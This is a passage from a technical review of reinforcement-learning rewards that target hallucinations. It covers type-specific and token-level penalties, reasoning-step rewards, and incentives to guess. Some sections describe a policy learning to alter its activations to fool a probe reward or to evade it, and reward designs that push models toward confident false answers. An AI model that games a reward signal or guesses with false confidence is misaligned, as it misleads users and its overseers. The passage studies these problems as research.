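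Changing a reward's weight had similar effects. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 and left the other two weights, including the one for faithfulness, unchanged, the share of relevant sub-sentences fell from 63.7% to 42.5% and the share of faithful sentences rose from 76.0% to 86.0%. They argue that a strong relevance reward discourages the policy from quoting the passages, and that quoted text is nearly always faithful.

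Some of that rise may come from scoring answers by the share of their sentences that are faithful. More than 80% of the faithfulness errors that workers marked were in the direct answer to the question, not in the background around it. An answer with one false sentence and two copied ones scores 67%. If the policy copies two more sentences, the score rises to 80%, but the answer to the question is still wrong. The average length rose from 75 to 110 as the relevance weight fell, so added sentences like these are likely to account for part of the gain. A count of false statements per answer would show how much, but Wu and colleagues report only shares.

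### Objects, attributes and relations in images

In *FGAIF*, Jing and Du (2024) applied the same design to a model that describes images and answers questions about them. They divided its errors into three types: objects that aren't in the image, wrong attributes such as colour or size, and wrong relations between objects, such as their positions. The image takes the place of the source document, so all three are faithfulness errors.

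AI models labelled the training data, with no human annotators. ChatGPT split each response into single claims of the three types, and LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model, checked every claim against the image. If any claim of a given type failed, the sub-sentence containing it was labelled with that type of error. Three reward models were trained on these labels, and PPO was then used to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model to avoid the errors the reward models detected.

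On MMHal-Bench, a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations, the trained model outscored LLaVA-RLHF, a model of the same size trained with ordinary RLHF on human preferences. It scored 3.58 against 1.83 for objects, 3.21 against 2.42 for attributes, and 3.33 against 2.25 for relations. Jing and Du then removed the rewards one at a time. In the table, the caption column gives the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image, and POPE is a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present.

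| Rewards used in training | Absent objects in captions | POPE (F1) | Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.9% | 83.4 | 36% |
| No object reward | 4.7% | 81.5 | 56% |
| No attribute reward | 4.1% | 82.4 | 45% |
| No relation reward | 4.2% | 82.6 | 44% |
| One general reward | 4.7% | 81.4 | 60% |
| No reinforcement learning | 4.8% | 81.0 | 67% |

The captions and POPE both test objects, and the object reward accounted for most of the improvement on both. With only the attribute and relation rewards, the share of absent objects in the captions was 4.7%, almost the same as without reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the object reward reduces object errors and that the other two rewards can't replace it. Removing the attribute or relation reward also made the object scores slightly worse, which suggests some spill-over between error types. But the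 differences in the captions are only 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points, and the results have no margins of error.

Jing and Du report separate scores for objects, attributes and relations only for the full system, so their experiment doesn't show whether removing the attribute reward brings back attribute errors in particular. Reinforcement learning also accounts for less of the improvement than a comparison with the original LLaVA model suggests. In that model's captions, 9.1% of the objects were absent from the image, but the share was already down to 4.8% in the version without reinforcement learning.

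Both versions learned from labels produced by AI, and the one with a single general reward did much worse than the one with three rewards. However, the general reward scored whole responses, so this comparison, like the one by Wu and colleagues, can't separate the effect of splitting rewards by error type from the effect of assigning them to specific parts of a response.

### Six types of mathematical error

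*FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) separates error type from position more cleanly, but it doesn't train a policy. An unmodified Llama-3-70B writes 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, six other models score every step, and the solution with the highest total score becomes the answer. The results therefore show whether labels by type help to pick a good solution, but not whether a policy trained on those labels would make fewer errors of each type or develop new ones.

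Each model is trained to detect one type of error: contradicting the problem, contradicting an earlier step, ignoring an instruction, miscalculating, misstating a real fact, or inventing one. The training examples were made by having Llama-3-70B insert errors of a chosen type into correct solutions. The six models are not very accurate, with F1 scores on inserted errors ranging from 40 to 61 and averaging 50.

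The formula in the paper needs a correction before anyone reuses it. Li, Luo and Du define R_t(x, y_i) as the probability that step i contains an error of type t, and they score a whole solution as

R(x, y) = Σ_t Σ_i log R_t(x, y_i).

R_t must in practice be the probability that the step is free of error t, because the paper elsewhere describes correct steps as having a probability close to 1, and its worked example treats a low score as a sign of an error. Under the paper's literal wording, picking the highest score would select the solution most likely to contain every type of error.

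Even with that correction, the sum depends on length, although the paper claims that it doesn't. Suppose all six models give every correct step a score of 0.9. A correct solution with five steps then totals −3.2, while a correct one with ten steps totals −6.3. If one model detects an error in a five-step solution and scores that step 0.07, the total is −5.7, which is still higher than the total for the correct ten-step solution. As a training reward, this formula would favour short solutions.

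The table shows how often each way of choosing among the 64 solutions led to the right final answer. GSM8K contains school-level problems and MATH contains harder ones. All the scoring models use Longformer, the same small network that Wu and colleagues used.

| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Most common final answer | 88% | 48% |
| One model, scores steps, no types | 89% | 54% |
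| Six models, one per type, score whole solutions | 89% | 53% |
| Six models, one per type, score steps | 94% | 57% |
| One model, scores steps, names the type | 90% | 54% |

The second and fourth rows use the same training examples and both score single steps, but the six typed models did 5 points better on GSM8K and 3 points better on MATH. Nearly all of this advantage disappeared when a single model had to learn all six types (last row), so the types alone may not explain it. Li, Luo and Du attribute the drop to the training data, in which most steps have no error, so the single model learned to answer "no error" too often. Another possibility is that six separately trained models make different mistakes, and adding up their scores cancels some of them. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training six models without types and adding up their scores in the same way.

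Removing any one of the six models lowered accuracy. In a version built on Llama-3-8B, removing the calculation model lowered it most, by 4 points on GSM8K and 5 on MATH, and removing the instruction model lowered it least, by 1 and 2 points. This ablation counts only correct final answers, so it doesn't show which errors got through. In the paper's worked example, the system missed an error when it gave a score of 0.87 to a step that calculates 2 × 5 × 7 as 74, though it correctly scored the next step at 0.07 for contradicting earlier ones.

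### Spill-over from one kind of error to another

A full test would train a separate policy to reduce each kind of error, then measure every kind in every policy, to show both the effect on the targeted errors and the side effects on the others. No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this for reinforcement learning against types of hallucination. *Gym-V* (2026) made a similar comparison across six categories of visual task, such as geometry, and found that training on a broad category helped with others while training on a narrow one could hurt them. *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) made one across types of hallucination in vision-language models and claims little interference between them, but its method adjusts the model's internal activations while it answers and uses no reward.

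Newer systems often label errors by type and then merge the labels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, trained a detector that identifies the type of error in a model's reasoning about satellite and aerial images. The model receives the diagnosis as text and revises its response. But the reward reduces the diagnosis to a single faithfulness score between 0 and 1, combined with accuracy, improvement after revision, format, and a penalty for making a correct answer wrong. The system improved average scores on four benchmarks by up to 11.6 points. Because the reward includes only one faithfulness score, the gain isn't evidence for or against rewarding each type separately.

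The clearest recent evidence of spill-over comes from rewards for correct final answers. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that GRPO with this reward alone made small models' reasoning less faithful to the supplied text. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) found the same in medical question answering, where faithfulness to the retrieved evidence fell steadily as accuracy rose. Adding a faithfulness reward raised the ratings for factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 and for avoiding overclaiming from 3.00 to 4.40. The rating for correctness hardly changed, at 4.35 against 4.38.

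A further check suggests that the faithfulness reward changed how the medical model used retrieved evidence. When irrelevant text replaced that evidence, accuracy fell by 17 points in the model trained with the faithfulness reward, but by only 5 points in the model trained only on correct answers, which had been relying mostly on its memory.

Factuality and faithfulness can also conflict, as in the example of Curie's misprinted birth year. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) found that popular methods for making models more factual made them much worse at following a supplied text. The texts were outdated or deliberately false, so a model that sticks to the truth fails the test by design, and the result is weak evidence about faithfulness to accurate documents. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024) found a milder imbalance in the other direction. Models fine-tuned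 to follow instructions were more faithful than their base versions, while factuality improved slightly or declined, with one exception.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, come closest to the square table. They studied two kinds of error and trained deepseek-llm-7b with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to represent factuality, and PDTB, a benchmark about how parts of a text relate to each other, to represent faithfulness.

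| Fine-tuned on | Faithfulness (PDTB) | Factuality (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15.1 | 59.5 |
| PDTB | 20.1 | 46.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.5 | 64.3 |

Each kind of training improved its own score by about 5 points and lowered the other by about 12. A simpler explanation than a severe trade-off is that fine-tuning on one narrow dataset damages unrelated skills. The TruthfulQA score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. After training on PDTB, the share of true answers fell by 5 points and the share of informative answers by 13, so the model mostly became less informative. Fine-tuning a third model on something unrelated to hallucination would show how much of the loss is ordinary forgetting.

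Wang and colleagues also argue that a model's internal representations of factuality and faithfulness must overlap, and that one intervention could therefore improve both. Their proof assumes that any mixture of a factual and a faithful representation is both factual and faithful. That assumption already implies the overlap, so the proof adds no support beyond the experiments.

Studies that use preference pairs, mostly with DPO, report milder effects. *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness* (2025) trained separately on each type of question about image quality. Training on one type improved results most clearly on that type's test set, but it also improved results on the other types. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) removed one type of pair at a time while keeping the total number of pairs fixed. Performance usually dropped on benchmarks with questions similar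 to those removed, which suggests that the model had partly learned the form of the question. However, removing pairs about attributes hurt performance on every benchmark.

A reward for one quality can improve another more than a direct reward does. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to describe in words what another model's activations represent. Rewarding only the gist of the descriptions improved their details more than rewarding the details did. Those rewards measured the quality of descriptions, though, and rewards against specific types of hallucination may work differently.

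*OmniDPO* (2025) studied a model that handles sound and video. Training on preferences about only sound or only video made the model more resistant to hallucination overall, but on one benchmark it worsened performance on the one left out. Training on both avoided this loss. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' ablation, faithfulness fell below its starting level only when it had no reward of its own. A developer who wants to reduce one kind of error would therefore do well to keep at least a small reward on the others and to measure all of them.

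## Does it help to penalise the exact claim or word that is false?

Wu and colleagues, like Jing and Du, split the reward by kind of error as well as by position. Most later methods judge each claim only as supported or unsupported, and focus on where to apply the reward. These methods need a program to find the tokens that express the claim and a rule to set how much credit each token gets.

### From a verdict to a reward

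Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) introduced RLFH, an early method of this kind, in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. The model being trained also judges its own responses. It splits each response into sentences and each sentence into single statements, then compares each statement with retrieved Wikipedia passages. It labels the statement correct or wrong, or vague if the passages don't settle the matter, with separate labels for statements that the response hedged. It also rates from 1 to 5 how much the statement helps answer the question. A string-matching program then finds the words in the response that the statement came from, and the reward is applied to the last token of those words.

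In the settings for Qwen2.5-7B, a correct statement earns a reward of 0.45 and a wrong one −1.7. Both are multiplied by 1.25 if the statement directly answers the question, giving about 0.56 and −2.13. With these rewards alone, making a statement raises the expected reward only if it has at least a 79% chance of being true. But each sentence also earns a reward for being informative, based on the ratings, not on truth. Wen and colleagues added it to stop the policy from refusing to answer or answering in a few words. This reward is about 0.97 for a sentence with one directly relevant statement, which lowers the threshold to 43%. The combined reward therefore favours some statements that are more likely false than true. With the settings for Llama-3.1-8B, the threshold is 59%.

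The penalty also affects tokens before the last one in the statement, because RLFH trains with PPO, which passes credit back to earlier tokens. With RLFH's settings, the unpredicted part of a penalty shrinks by 5% with each token going back, so a token ten places earlier still receives about 60% of it.

After training on 10,000 questions that require combining facts, the average share of true statements on three test sets rose from 63.8% to 66.8% for Qwen and from 63.9% to 68.6% for Llama. Part of this gain comes from saying less. The trained Qwen model responded to 59% of prompts asking for biographies, down from 73%. It made fewer false claims on average (15.5, down from 23.1), but also fewer true ones (17.5, down from 20.9).

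### Penalising only "11.4%"

In BALTO, Li and colleagues trace each false claim to the words that make it false. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, extracts each claim in a response and checks it against the supplied documents. If the claim fails, the model copies the shortest piece of text responsible for the error, and a program matches that text to the response's tokens. If the model can't isolate the error, the whole claim counts as wrong.

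Each token then gets one of three advantages:

- −1 if it is part of an error,
- N⁻ / N⁺ if it belongs to a supported claim, where N⁻ is the number of false tokens in the response and N⁺ the number of supported ones,
- 0 otherwise, which includes the sound words inside a false claim.

Li and colleagues give the example of a response stating that total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024, where only the figure is wrong. Suppose "11.4%" takes up 5 tokens, the whole claim 15, and the supported claims elsewhere in the response 100. The 5 tokens of the figure each get a reward of −1, the 100 supported tokens each get +0.05, and the other 10 tokens of the revenue claim get 0, so the rewards add up to zero.

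If the penalty covered the whole claim, all 15 tokens would get −1. Training would then make the model less likely to write "total revenue declined by", which is also how a correct version of the sentence would begin. The model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning revenue. The narrow penalty lowers the probability of the figure but not of the words before it.

But lowering the probability of "11.4%" makes every alternative relatively more likely, including other wrong figures, without indicating which one is right. BALTO also gives no credit to a response without errors, because Li and colleagues didn't want to reward padding with safe claims. As a result, training reinforces the right figure only when it appears in a response that has an error elsewhere.

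### Why the true words need credit too

Li and colleagues varied the credit Qwen3-8B received for supported tokens on FinLLM-Eval, the financial question benchmark they had used to measure how sparse hallucinated tokens are. In the table, faithfulness is the share of responses with no unsupported claim, and informativeness is the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response to the same question. The last column is the product of the two.

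| Credit for each supported token | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (N⁻ / N⁺) | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6% |
| Half of the balanced amount | 87.5% | 43.4% | 38.0% |
| Twice the balanced amount | 90.2% | 54.1% | 48.8% |
| None | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Always +1 | 49.6% | 77.4% | 38.4% |

With penalties alone, responses contained fewer claims and were less faithful than with balanced credit. With a fixed credit of +1, however, the policy kept making claims because the reward for each supported token was as large as the penalty for a false one, and half of its responses contained an error.

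The method also depends on accurate labels. When Li and colleagues hid 20% of the false tokens from the penalty, the product fell from 53.6% to 48.7%. When they marked 20% of the supported tokens as false, it fell to 33.2%. They conclude that wrongly penalising true words does more harm than missing false ones. But the comparison is uneven because supported tokens far outnumber false ones, so the second change corrupted many more labels. In a human check of 90 samples, about 19% of the claims the checker flagged were sound, so the method penalises some true words even without added noise.

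The most useful comparison for BALTO is with GRPO using a reward equal to the share of claims that the same checker accepts. This baseline uses the same kind of verdicts but gives every token in a response the same advantage. On FinLLM-Eval, BALTO scored 0.8 points higher than this baseline on faithfulness and 6.8 points higher on informativeness. On RAGTruth, it scored 6.4 points higher on faithfulness but 2.7 points lower on informativeness. Over all six combinations of model and benchmark, BALTO beat the strongest baseline by an average of 3.1 points on faithfulness and 2.7 points on the product of faithfulness and informativeness.

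For the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, training lowered the product on two benchmarks, from 62.2% to 53.3% on RAGTruth and from 57.1% to 37.3% on FinLLM-Eval. The trained model was more faithful but made fewer claims. The checker that supplied the training labels also scored faithfulness at test time, which may make the results look better than they are. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, compared the responses in pairs. On FinLLM-Eval, the GRPO baseline beat BALTO in 37% of comparisons when both used the larger model, but in 58% when both used the smaller one.

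### Rewarding the steps in a chain of reasoning

A reasoning model writes many sentences before its answer, and grading with an answer key checks none of them. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* measured how much unsupported reasoning this misses in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that answered questions about news articles. The article supported 67% of the model's answers, but only 6% of its reasoning chains were free of unsupported sentences. Many of those sentences had little to do with the answer, and leaving them out of the count raises the 6% to 39%.

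Errors in the steps behind a correct answer can still matter for other questions. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions based on the unsupported steps, and the model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of them. That figure is close to a worst case, because only the most damaging of five candidate questions was kept for each example.

The training method FaithRL scores each sentence of the reasoning with HHEM, a small classifier that judges whether a text supports a claim. If the final answer is right, each token in a supported sentence gets +1 and each token in an unsupported one gets −1. The method also penalises repetition, because the model could otherwise collect reward for sentences that are faithful but add nothing. If the answer is wrong, every token gets −1, so even true steps are penalised.

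FaithRL also changes which responses the policy learns from. It cuts a chain at the first unsupported sentence, keeps the part before the cut, and has the model continue from there. The group then contains two responses with the same beginning. If the original receives reward R and the new one R′, the shared beginning receives the average, (R + R′)/2. Relative to that average, the old ending receives −(R′ − R)/2 and the new ending +(R′ − R)/2, which isolates the effect of the step where the two responses diverge.

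This resampling matters more than the scores on sentences. The table shows averages over five question-answering benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Faithful answers | Answer accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO, reward for the answer only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FaithRL without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |

Without resampling, the sentence-level rewards barely changed faithfulness and left it 10 points below ordinary GRPO, although accuracy was much higher. Resampling often produces a better step, whereas a score of −1 only marks the bad one.

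The paper reports that FaithRL beat the best baseline by an average of 1.73 points for faithfulness and 7.29 for accuracy. The averages are smaller, about 1.3 and 4.4 points, when FaithRL is compared with the strongest baseline for each of the three models. The faithfulness gains for the individual models were 2.5, 1.3 and 0.2 points, and the last is well within the variation between runs. The reasoning itself improved more clearly. On the news questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly, the share of unsupported sentences in its reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5%.

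### Using the model's own agreement

Sometimes a model writes a false step even though it knows the fact. For example, it might know that Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911 but write 1910 in the middle of a long calculation. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took wrong answers from two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and had a much larger model find the faulty step. If the step misstated a fact, they asked the original model about that fact separately. The model answered correctly in nearly 70% of these cases.

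Errors like this should vary from one response to the next, so Hu and colleagues check each step against the other responses in the group that GRPO already generates. The model scores a step +1 if another response supports it, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise, and responses with correct answers get more weight. Steps with above-average agreement then get a larger share of the credit when the response did well and a smaller share of the blame when it did badly. The method needs no reference documents but, like other agreement checks, it can't catch a misconception that the model repeats every time.

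Hu and colleagues report an overall improvement of 1.8% over their baseline on a mix of mathematics and hallucination tests. For Qwen3-4B-Base, much of the gain was in mathematics. With their method, the model solved 13 of the 30 problems in a 2025 competition within 32 attempts, compared with 8 with GRPO. It scored 52.4 on the hallucination benchmark HaluEval, compared with 51.1 with GRPO and 54.3 with FSPO, an earlier method that checks each step against evidence.

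### Adjusting credit by how far to trust the verdict

FARCA, by Xie and colleagues, checks individual facts within the reasoning and allows for mistakes by the checker. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into facts and identifies the tokens each fact came from. HHEM then scores how well the evidence supports each fact, with a score r from −1 (unsupported) to +1 (supported). To estimate how reliable that verdict is, FARCA removes the most relevant evidence sentence and runs HHEM again. If the score changes a lot, the verdict probably depended on that sentence, so FARCA gives the verdict a reliability weight w close to 1. If the score hardly changes, w is lower.

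The advantage of the fact's tokens combines the response's own advantage A with the verdict:

new advantage = (1 − w) · A + w · r · |A|.

Suppose a response reaches the wrong answer and has A = −1, but contains a well-supported fact with r = 0.9 and w = 0.8. The tokens stating that fact get 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.9 = +0.52, so training reinforces them despite the wrong answer.

The formula seems to work less well for false claims. Evidence that never supported a claim should give a low score both before and after the removal, so the score hardly changes and w is about 0.31 with the published settings. If r = −1 and the response has A = +1, the false claim ends up with 0.69 − 0.31 = +0.38, so training still reinforces it, only less than the rest of the response. During FARCA's training, about 11% of the text segments containing facts changed sign. A lower reward for the whole response also discourages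 false claims, but applying rewards to specific segments does more to protect true facts than to penalise invented ones.

Xie and colleagues trained two models with 3 billion parameters and tested them on four hallucination benchmarks. FARCA's average was higher than that of the strongest factuality baseline, which scores whole reasoning steps, by 1.75 points for Qwen2.5 (25.4 against 23.6) and 2.21 points for Llama-3.2 (20.6 against 18.4). Much of the improvement didn't depend on fact-checking. GRPO with rewards only for format and correct answers raised Qwen2.5's average from 17.9 to 23.2. KnowRL and FSPO, two other methods that reward factual reasoning, averaged lower than this plain GRPO for both models.

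Better factual credit may not explain all of FARCA's lead. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the Qwen model trained with FARCA scored 63.2%, against 53.2% with plain GRPO on the same data. Yet the mathematics examples in FARCA's training used standard GRPO, without factual rewards. Xie and colleagues don't explain why FARCA should help so much with mathematics, and another difference between the training runs could have raised both the factual and the mathematics scores.

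### Rewards from internal activations

All these methods evaluate the text itself, whereas *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input, in this case to estimate whether the model has invented an entity, such as a person or a book. Once trained on labelled examples, a probe can score new text without searching for evidence each time, so it needs little enough compute to run throughout reinforcement learning.

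BALTO's reward is meant to make the false words less likely, while the reward in *Features as Rewards* trains the model to retract or correct a claim about an invented entity after writing it. If a biography names a childhood friend Curie never had, the model could withdraw the name or replace it with a real person's.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, because a correction requires the right fact. Rewarding both equally would encourage the policy to retract nearly everything, so the training includes a constraint that keeps retractions and corrections in a set ratio. The designer chooses this ratio, but the right mix depends on how often the model can supply the correct fact. If it rarely can, requiring a fixed share of corrections could push it to replace one fabricated claim with another, and only the probe would guard against this.

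A probe can also fail as a reward. If it reads the activations of the policy being trained, the policy may learn to change its activations without correcting its false claims. Reading the activations from a frozen copy of the model prevents this, but the policy can still learn to write false text that the probe does not flag.

The reported result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but this figure uses best-of-32 sampling, in which the system generates 32 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. This selection can greatly reduce hallucinations without any training. If a single attempt to fix a claim has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. A real scorer won't find a successful attempt as reliably as a perfect one would, but selection alone was enough to produce FG-PRM's gains in mathematics.

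The 58% reduction therefore combines the effects of training and sampling. The training effect is the difference between the trained and original models when each gets one attempt, and the sampling effect is the original model's improvement when the probe picks the best of 32 attempts. Someone who uses the trained model normally, with one response per question, gets only the training effect and shouldn't expect a 58% reduction.

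### The same verdicts, placed differently

Comparisons between complete systems can't show how much it helps to penalise the exact claim or word that is false, because the systems also differ in their checkers, data and formulas. Three papers include experiments that isolate this effect better by keeping the method the same and changing how much text shares each reward. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are comparable only within a row.

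| Experiment | Whole response | Sentence | Single claim | Wrong words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B (share of true statements) | 65.1 | 65.5 | 66.8 | – |
| Wen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B (same measure) | 64.7 | 66.9 | 68.6 | – |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B (four hallucination benchmarks) | – | 24.4 | 25.4 | – |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B (faithfulness × informativeness) | – | – | 38.6 | 53.6 |

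Placing the penalty more precisely gave better results in every row of the table. The cleanest test is the experiment by Xie and colleagues. They calculated the advantage for each fact exactly as before, then averaged the advantages within each sentence and applied the average to all its tokens. This lowered the score by just under 1 point. Dropping the reliability weights, so that every verdict counted fully, lowered it by about the same amount.

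In RLFH, moving from response-level to claim-level rewards raised scores by 1.7 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Llama. The verdicts behind the two rewards weren't strictly the same, because each policy judged its own statements and the policies grew apart during training. Llama's gain is also an average over three test sets, and on one of them the sentence-level reward did as well as the claim-level one (78.9 against 78.6).

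Li and colleagues found by far the largest effect. When they extended the penalty from the wrong words to the whole claim, faithfulness fell from 92.5% to 82.4% and informativeness from 57.9% to 46.8%. Some of this damage may come from larger updates, because the wider penalty also increased the total credit. In the revenue example, the penalties go from 5 to 15, and the balancing rule triples the positive credit to match. A fairer test would scale the wide penalty down to the same total and cover more than one model and one benchmark. None of the three papers reports margins of error for these comparisons.

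A developer whose checker is unreliable may gain as much from improving it as from placing the penalty more precisely. When Wen and colleagues kept the reward on single claims and changed only the checker, the average score ranged from 64.3 to 66.8 for Qwen and from 66.3 to 68.6 for Llama. These differences of 2.5 and 2.3 points are about as large as the gains from moving the reward from the whole response to single claims.

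## Does reinforcement learning make false answers more confident and more convincing?

The rewards described so far are based on whether a claim is true. The harm a false claim does also depends on whether it is confident, meaning the model signals no doubt, and whether it is convincing, meaning readers believe it. A bare "1910" for Curie's second Nobel Prize is confident, but a reader who has the right date will reject it. A wrong answer that begins with "I think" and then cites plausible evidence is less confident and may convince more people. Researchers can measure confidence from the model's output, but they need people who might be fooled to measure how convincing an answer is.

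Reinforcement learning can make false answers both more confident and more convincing, for different reasons. If only correct answers earn a reward, training favors guessing over answering "I don't know". If the reward comes from human approval, training favors answers that look right, even when they are wrong.

### When admitting ignorance earns nothing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They argue that models guess like this because most tests reward it, giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, so even a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance,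 has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 4 of them right and scores 64, but also gives 36 false answers. A developer who picks models by score will pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

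The argument is about tests, but verifiable-reward training usually scores answers the same way. Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes eight responses to a hard problem: four abstentions, three wrong guesses and one lucky correct guess. The correct guess gets an advantage of about +2.6, and the other seven, including the abstentions, get about −0.4 each. If none of the guesses is right, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from them. So an abstention never gets a positive advantage, and it gets a negative one whenever a guess in the same group is correct.

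This reward doesn't depend on tone, however. "1911" and "probably 1911" earn the same reward, so by the formula for the optimal policy, their relative odds should not change. The incentive to guess should make a model answer more questions it ought to have declined, but it gives no reason to expect the answers to sound more certain.

Pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, so the model has plenty to guess about. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will make errors even if its training data contain none. Their proof treats the probability a model gives a statement as a test of whether the statement is valid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen often enough. Any such test will misjudge many of these facts, and the proof shows that a model whose test fails this often must also generate errors. If 20% of the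 birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

That bound holds only for a model that is well calibrated in a specific statistical sense, which ordinary pretraining encourages. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Post-training could teach them to abstain, but rewarding only correct answers encourages them to guess.

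Kalai and colleagues propose changing tests so that each question states a confidence threshold t and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above the threshold, as with Kang and colleagues' training rewards for true and false facts. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

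The argument shows what a perfect test-taker would do, but not how much real training changes a model. Vempala, one of the paper's authors, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment in which, according to the notes published with its code, four frontier models answered 4,326 short factual questions under different instructions about abstaining. The experiment tests whether models can adjust how often they guess, but not whether training made them guess.

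### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) directly tested the effect of training. They used PPO to train four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then gave the models questions that have no answer.

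The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make such questions by altering solvable problems, for example by deleting a necessary fact. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The altered version leaves out "starting from 1", so many answers are possible. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers, did the algebra correctly and answered 37.

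All four models refused less often after training, with the largest relative drops above 80%. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. But refusal rates were already low before training, so training worsened an existing problem.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Each cell in the table shows the figure for ordinary training, followed by the figure for training with this mixture. The last column is the average of the five reported accuracy scores for solvable problems.

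| Model | Refused: word problems | Refused: factual questions | Refused: altered competition problems | Accuracy on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49% → 47% |

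The mixture worked for the three larger models but lowered their accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The smallest model did not refuse reliably until 30% of the problems in the mixture were unanswerable. At 50%, some models lost much more accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from about 55% to 45%.

Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, because refusals also rose on factual questions that were nothing like the training problems. The test can't establish this, because every factual question in it was unanswerable and a model that refused all factual questions would score 100%. A fair test would include answerable factual questions and count how many the model wrongly refuses. The reward also teaches a model to recognise faulty questions, not to judge its own knowledge, since refusing a solvable problem earned no reward even if the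 problem was far too hard for the model.

The labels and the measure also have problems. When two of the authors checked 300 of o3-mini's altered problems, about 13% failed, so training sometimes rewarded refusing a problem that was still solvable. Only the exact words "I don't know" in the final answer box counted as a refusal, so a model that wrote "not enough information" there failed the test, and part of the fall in refusals could be a change in wording. The paper describes the new answers as confident, but its experiments measured only whether the models answered, not how certain they sounded.

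Much larger models also guess often. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, correctly answered 57% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis. That was the highest score on the test at the time. The model gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the remaining questions, or a little under 40 per 100 questions overall, and abstained on about 5 per 100. This fits the guessing argument, but without a score for the same model before reinforcement learning, it doesn't show that the training caused the guessing.

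### Reward models that favour certainty

A reward model trained on human comparisons can directly favour a confident tone. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had several reward models rate responses with confidence scores attached. The models tended to rate a response higher if it stated high confidence, whether or not it was good.

Even a small bias of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose the reward model adds one point for stating an answer with certainty, and the coefficient β on the KL penalty is 0.5. Under the optimal policy, the odds of the certain version over the hedged version of the same answer grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, with no change in accuracy.

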